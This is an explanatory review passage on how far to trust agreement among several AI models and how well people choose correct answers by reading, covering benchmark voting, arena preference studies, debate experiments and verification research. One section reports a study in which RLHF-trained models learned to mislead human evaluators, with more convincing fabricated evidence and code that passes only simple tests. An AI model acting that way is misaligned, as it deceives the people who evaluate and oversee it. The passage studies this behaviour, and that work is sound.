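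Models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different fifth. How much the responses differed in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). The finding may help someone choose a second model, but even the most different pairs shared errors more often than chance. The researchers did not test whether choosing such pairs improves the result of a vote.

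### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models, without internet access, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

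Majority voting was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models. The average model was right 74.6% of the time, and a user who picked one at random would have gained almost ten percentage points, on average, by voting instead. The researchers conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows to use Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Shared mistakes limited the vote's accuracy. If 15 models with the average accuracy had made independent mistakes, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Large differences in ability also mattered, because the vote of Command R, which was 57.7% accurate, counted as much as Gemini's.

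Manrique and colleagues interpret the 98.4% as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. The figure is weak evidence for this, because with many candidates and few options, at least one candidate is likely to be right by chance. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

Some of the shared errors came from the questions. Of the ten hardest, two depended on a document the models had not received, which asking another model can't supply. One depended on a court ruling from after their training, and one contained a contradictory answer option. Models of similar ability answered more alike than models from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

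### When voting beats the best model

When models differ in ability, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone, even if their mistakes are independent. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, two others are right 70% of the time, and all three err independently. Their vote is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the best model's 90%. If the weaker two are right 80% of the time, the vote is right 92.8% of the time. The vote beats the best model only if the weaker two are each right more than 75% of the time, and they usually need to be more accurate than that if they share the best model's mistakes.

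*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the strongest case for voting across models. Its main panel was Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each from a different company. Errors correlated at 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between different Qwen models and 0.47 between models from different companies. Asking another company's model therefore gave more new information than asking the same model again, though far less than an independent opinion would.

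A vote over one answer from each of the four models was right on 70% of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, compared with 43.3% for a vote over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B. The other models might have been better at these problems, so Liu also compared panels of the same size and average accuracy. Panels of different models still beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, or about four or five problems.

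These gains may be smaller in practice. The panel's vote was right on only 36.9% of GPQA-Diamond questions, while Ding found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 63% of a smaller set right. Something in Liu's set-up probably lowered the models' scores. Liu also acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest model when the models' abilities are very unequal, but argues that users rarely know in advance which model is strongest.

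The results in this section are compatible. Voting across models works best when the models are about equally good, when many different wrong answers are possible, and when the user doesn't know which model is best. It works poorly on questions with few options or a common misconception, and when a weak model's vote counts as much as a strong one's. A developer who has checked several models on similar bugs and found one clearly better should normally use that one, and treat disagreement from the others as a reason to check its answer rather than overrule it.

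### What a second model's answer tells a user

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, their correlation is 0.5, and two wrong answers match 60% of the time. Both are right with probability $0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.72$ and both wrong with probability $0.2^2 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12$. They agree on a wrong answer with probability $0.12 \times 0.6 = 0.072$. If they agree, the answer is right with probability

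$$\frac{0.72}{0.72 + 0.072} \approx 91\%$$

If the models' errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would have a 96% chance of being correct and a 4% chance of being wrong. Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is correct, but the actual risk of error is more than twice that 4%.

Disagreement between these two models changes the chance that an answer is right more than agreement does. They disagree on 20.8% of questions, and each model's answer is then right only 38% of the time. Both are wrong in 23% of the disagreements. The second model would give a different answer on 64% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 88% if their errors were independent.

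When two models disagree, the weaker model's answer should count for less. If a model with 90% accuracy disagrees with one with 70% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, the stronger model is right 79% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, it is right about 93% of the time, because the weaker model is rarely right when the stronger one is wrong.

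In Liu's tests, agreement between models was a more reliable sign of correctness on some tasks than on others. When all four models agreed, their answer was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 77% on GPQA-Diamond and 70% on MMLU-Pro. On MMLU-Pro, all four gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions. Liu also compared the models' programs by running them on the same inputs. When all the programs behaved alike, they passed the hidden tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they did not.

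Disagreement between models can also show when asking more of them would help. Liu asked two models first, and asked the other two only if the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's 95.6% accuracy with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of 4.

Yang, Li and colleagues built AgentAuditor, a system that finds the step where several agents' reasoning diverges and has a model compare their arguments from there. They tested it on grade-school problems where most agents were wrong but at least one was right. It chose the right answer in 65% of these cases, compared with 7% for an ordinary model judge. The agents ran on small Llama and Qwen models. The method can't help when every agent makes the same mistake.

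Two wrong patches for the invoice bug always match. With the same accuracy and correlation, a matching patch from a second company's model would therefore raise the chance that the first patch is right only from 80% to 86%. If the second patch instead differs by rounding the total, each patch has a 50% chance of being right.

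## Whether people pick the correct answer by reading

When two patches disagree and each has an even chance of being right, the developer may read both and keep the one that looks better. People choose this way whenever they have no test to run and don't look anything up. Researchers have studied such choices by asking people which answer they prefer, or by asking which one is correct and comparing the replies with a known solution. They have far more data on preferences, because websites collect millions of votes, but a preference is at best indirect evidence of correctness.

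### What side-by-side votes reward

An arena is a website that shows a user two anonymous answers to a request and asks which is better. The French government runs one called Compar:IA. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 of its French-language votes to see how the presentation of an answer related to winning. They started from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn votes into a ranking. It gives each language model a score $s$, and the difference between two scores determines the odds that one beats the other. The researchers added a term for each feature of presentation:

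$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is how much the two answers differ in feature $f$, such as the amount of bold text, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that difference goes with winning. The scores account for how popular each model is overall.

With all the features in the formula, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning. The odds were 16.8% higher for more varied vocabulary and 8.3% higher for greater length, while lists made no significant difference. These advantages are small in a single vote, since 11% higher odds mean winning 52.6% of the time instead of 50% against an otherwise equal answer. They matter more in a ranking, where adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

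The votes don't show whether presentation misled anyone. A longer answer may be more complete, and bold text can help a reader find the main point. If presentation only misled voters, the adjusted ranking should agree better with independent benchmarks, but the researchers found no good evidence that it did. The link between bold text and votes was considerably weaker in conversations with several turns. Perhaps people who read more rely less on formatting, but users also chose which conversations to continue, which could also explain the weaker link.

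None of these features measures correctness. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, included correctness in a study of votes from Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena. They had a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, and compared its decisions with the votes. Their measure, strength, is the agreement between the votes and the model's decisions beyond chance, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the answers differed in that trait. It ranges from −1 to 1.

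| The answer that… | Strength |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| provides more examples | 0.10 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| acknowledges its limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| is more concise | −0.09 |

Voters rewarded correctness, at least as Gemini judged it, but structure and length were more strongly linked to winning. This doesn't prove that people would choose a well-formatted wrong answer over a plain right one. A strength of 0.11 could mean that voters chose the more correct answer 55.5% of the time across all pairs. It could also mean that only a third of the pairs differed in correctness and voters chose the more correct answer in about two thirds of those. The negative figure for acknowledging uncertainty is more worrying for someone who wants the truth, because answers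 that admit real doubt tend to lose votes.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote for an ideal AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, and many people wanted a model to admit when it was unsure. The researchers also fact-checked 50 conversations from the same project, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Only 12 contained a response with factual claims, and 9 of those responses had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Many of the errors would have been hard to notice, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles by real authors.

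### Answers trained to win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people rate highly, may also teach a model to win approval rather than to be correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models from 2023. Llama 2 7B answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs.

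The researchers trained the first model on a reward that imitated human judgements, once using judgements of similar answers and once using preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the second model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often the readers and students approved a wrong answer.

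| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases are 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. The models barely became more accurate. After the first kind of training, readers were wrong about 58.5% of all the answers they judged, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

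Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Training therefore removed one of the few cues that had led people in earlier experiments to rely less on wrong answers. The programmers could write and run their own tests as well as read the programs. But wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests a programmer wrote, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read.

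These figures don't apply to the chatbots of 2026, which are far more capable than either model. They also depended on what the models were rewarded for. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, people approved wrong answers far less often.

The participants judged one answer at a time, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a correct answer beside the wrong one would have helped. But extra candidates give a reader more chances to approve something wrong. If someone judges three different wrong programs separately, and the judgements are independent, the chance of approving at least one is 65% at the rate of approving wrong answers before training and 86% at the rate after it.

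### How the other candidates change a judgement

People may judge an answer differently depending on which other answers they see with it. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. For example, a $600 phone can look like a better deal once a shop adds a plainly worse one for $599. In the same way, a patch that obviously doesn't work might make a similar patch with a less obvious error look correct.

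Liu and He (2024) tested the effect with web pages instead of AI answers in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*. They asked 617 people without medical training to research one of three questions about COVID-19 treatments and rate the credibility of the articles they read from 1 to 5. Every group's search results included an article with misinformation, whose summary had extra details such as the number of patients in a trial. Some groups also saw a decoy, an article on the same subtopic with an obviously false summary. Each cell gives the misinformation article's average rating without the decoy, then with it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

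| Participants | Blood pressure drugs | Hydroxychloroquine | Monoclonal antibodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.95 / 3.98 | 3.68 / 3.62 | 3.96 / 4.01 |
| Opened the decoy first | 3.95 / 4.44* | 3.68 / 3.82 | 3.96 / 3.82 |
| Opened all three main articles | 4.02 / 3.83 | 3.56 / 3.56 | 3.62 / 4.03* |
| Had a view on the question beforehand | 4.03 / 4.00 | 3.43 / 3.97* | 3.95 / 4.22 |
| Were unsure beforehand | 3.91 / 3.98 | 3.97 / 3.40* | 3.97 / 3.89 |

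The decoy made no significant difference across all participants. Within smaller groups, it raised the credibility of the misinformation in three of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in one. Some of these groups were defined partly by what people chose to click. The averages without a decoy are the same in the second row as in the first, so the second row seems to compare a self-selected group with everyone in the control condition. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that a bad option can sometimes make another look better to human readers. The effect was more consistent in several of the language models that rated the same articles, including GPT-4o.

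Candidates that closely resemble each other raise a different problem, which matters for repeated samples from one model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes to study what happens when the two answers come from related models. They added a multiplier $k$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = k\,(s_A - s_B)$$

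If $k$ is above 1, votes are more one-sided than the scores predict. Compared with unrelated models, $k$ was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of non-tied votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. Voters also declared ties more often between versions of one model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%). Votes from 2025 showed a similar pattern, with more uncertainty.

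Votes were more one-sided when the two answers were similar, probably because people compare similar answers on the few details that differ, while choosing between very different answers is more a matter of taste. Similar wording and formatting predicted one-sided votes better than similar meaning did. A developer with two nearly identical patches may therefore find it easy to prefer one. But the votes measured preference, not correctness, and she could choose a patch for its clearer comment rather than for rounding in the correct order.

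A reader could also treat near-copies as one option, which would make her more likely to choose the answer that differs from them. If the developer has no idea which of her four patches is right and picks one at random, she chooses the one unlike the other three a quarter of the time. If she treats the three similar patches as one option and picks at random between the two options, she chooses the different patch half the time, whereas it would never win a majority vote against the other three.

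Bakshi and colleagues looked for this effect by having four language models judge three answers at a time. Replacing an unrelated answer with a near-copy of one candidate raised the odds of the judges choosing the other candidate over it by about 10%. The effect was smaller and no longer significant when they compared choices within the same prompt. In a separate set of human ratings, the effect was clear for only one pair of models.

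### Hearing the case for each answer

The best evidence that people can choose well by reading comes from debates. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a less knowledgeable person judges. Debate is meant to give each system an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, which is missing when two answers are simply sampled. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time.

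Whether debate helps judges has depended on what the debaters knew that the judge didn't, according to the summary in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text hidden from the judge, and debate then worked better than consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters in the same kind of set-up. They found that debates helped weaker judges, and helped them more when the debaters were made more persuasive. They also swapped which debater argued for which answer, so that a preference for one position would not decide the outcome.

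When debaters know something the judge can't see, each can bring up evidence that the other left out. A lone adviser has no opponent to do this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in Michael and colleagues' consultancies with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. If everyone has the same information, a debate can add only reasoning. In that case, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly, though their judges were weak language models.

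Carro and colleagues tested people using debates in which the debaters had no hidden text. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. One group chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Another group questioned a single adviser instead of reading a debate.

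Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. These percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% is about 47% to 68%, so this result alone doesn't show that people did better than guessing after a debate. Part of the gain may reflect the low starting accuracy, since people who guessed again would move towards 50%.

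A larger sample, which adds participants who read a debate before discussing it with others, gives stronger evidence that people do better than guessing. Accuracy after the debate was 61.3% in this sample. Confidence also helped predict accuracy, as participants who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

Combining several readers' choices may help too. When groups voted after reading the same debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before they read it. People who then discussed the debate in small groups were no more accurate afterwards (62.2%) than before (63.0%).

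A chatbot that advises a developer is usually right far more than half the time, unlike the AI in a consultancy experiment. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this more realistic case in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model, an OpenAI system from 2023, was right most of the time. Its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Everyone could question the model freely, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

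Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant difference. Someone who always accepted the model's initial answer would have been right 75% of the time. Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Participants who read both arguments also gave slightly less accurate probabilities for their answers.

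The participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also incorrectly answered about 100 of the 576 questions it had got right, so they did no better than the model overall. Making people more willing to reject a model's answers improves their accuracy only if most of the answers they reject are wrong, and this gets harder as the model improves.

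The two experiments are therefore consistent. Debate looks useful compared with always following an adviser who is right half the time. But if readers are about 60% accurate after a debate, they would do better to follow a model that is right 75% of the time on the same questions. Debate is more useful when nobody knows which answer to trust, as when two equally good models disagree.

### What expertise changes

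General skill seems to help only a little. Findeis and colleagues compared expert and non-expert raters in another dataset of votes, and both groups favoured longer and more structured answers. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of experts and 0.37 for both sets of non-experts. The participants in Wen and colleagues' experiment also had relevant experience, but they approved many wrong answers within the time they had.

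Knowing the specific fact helps much more. In one of the conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked, a user who was an expert on Italian comics questioned the model until it made something up, and caught the error. An accountant who knows the tax rule could reject three of the four invoice patches as soon as she understood where each one rounds. A senior programmer who doesn't know the rule might read the code faster, but would have no better basis for choosing a patch.

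Recchia and colleagues found signs of the same thing when they reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which had more optimistic results. In that experiment, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. But on factual exam questions, participants were less likely to be right if they went beyond one exchange with the model. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That works as long as people can answer questions the model gets wrong, so the benefit shrinks as models get more questions right.

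People can mistake a firm opinion for expertise. Liu and He counted people as having prior knowledge if they answered yes or no to the medical question at the start, whether or not they were right. When a decoy was present, those people found the misinformation about hydroxychloroquine more credible, while people who had said they were unsure found it less credible. In another conversation in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's sample, a user dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines as propaganda.

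### When people check by reading more

Someone who doubts an answer can look for other sources, but then has to judge those sources too. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, gave 22 people four yes-or-no health questions and a screen with a web search on one side and a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 on the other. Participants answered each question before and after using these tools, and thought aloud as they worked. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

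| Question | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

Across the 88 sessions, people gave 56 correct answers before searching and 54 afterwards, while their average confidence more than doubled. Their answers became more accurate for the two treatments that work and less accurate for the two that don't.

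The researchers also recorded whether people tried to verify what they read by considering its source, comparing sources, looking for agreement among them, or checking it against what they already knew. Using at least one of these tactics had almost no correlation with giving the right answer (0.03), though with so few sessions the true correlation could be as high as about 0.2. People also verified more when they used both tools, which they did mostly on the two harder questions, so the difficulty of those questions could hide a benefit of verifying.

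Participants' most common tactic, which they used in 43 sessions, was to consider whether a source looked trustworthy. Nobody did this when using only the chatbot, which gave no sources by default. One participant did ask the chatbot which studies supported its claim about antioxidants, and reached the right answer.
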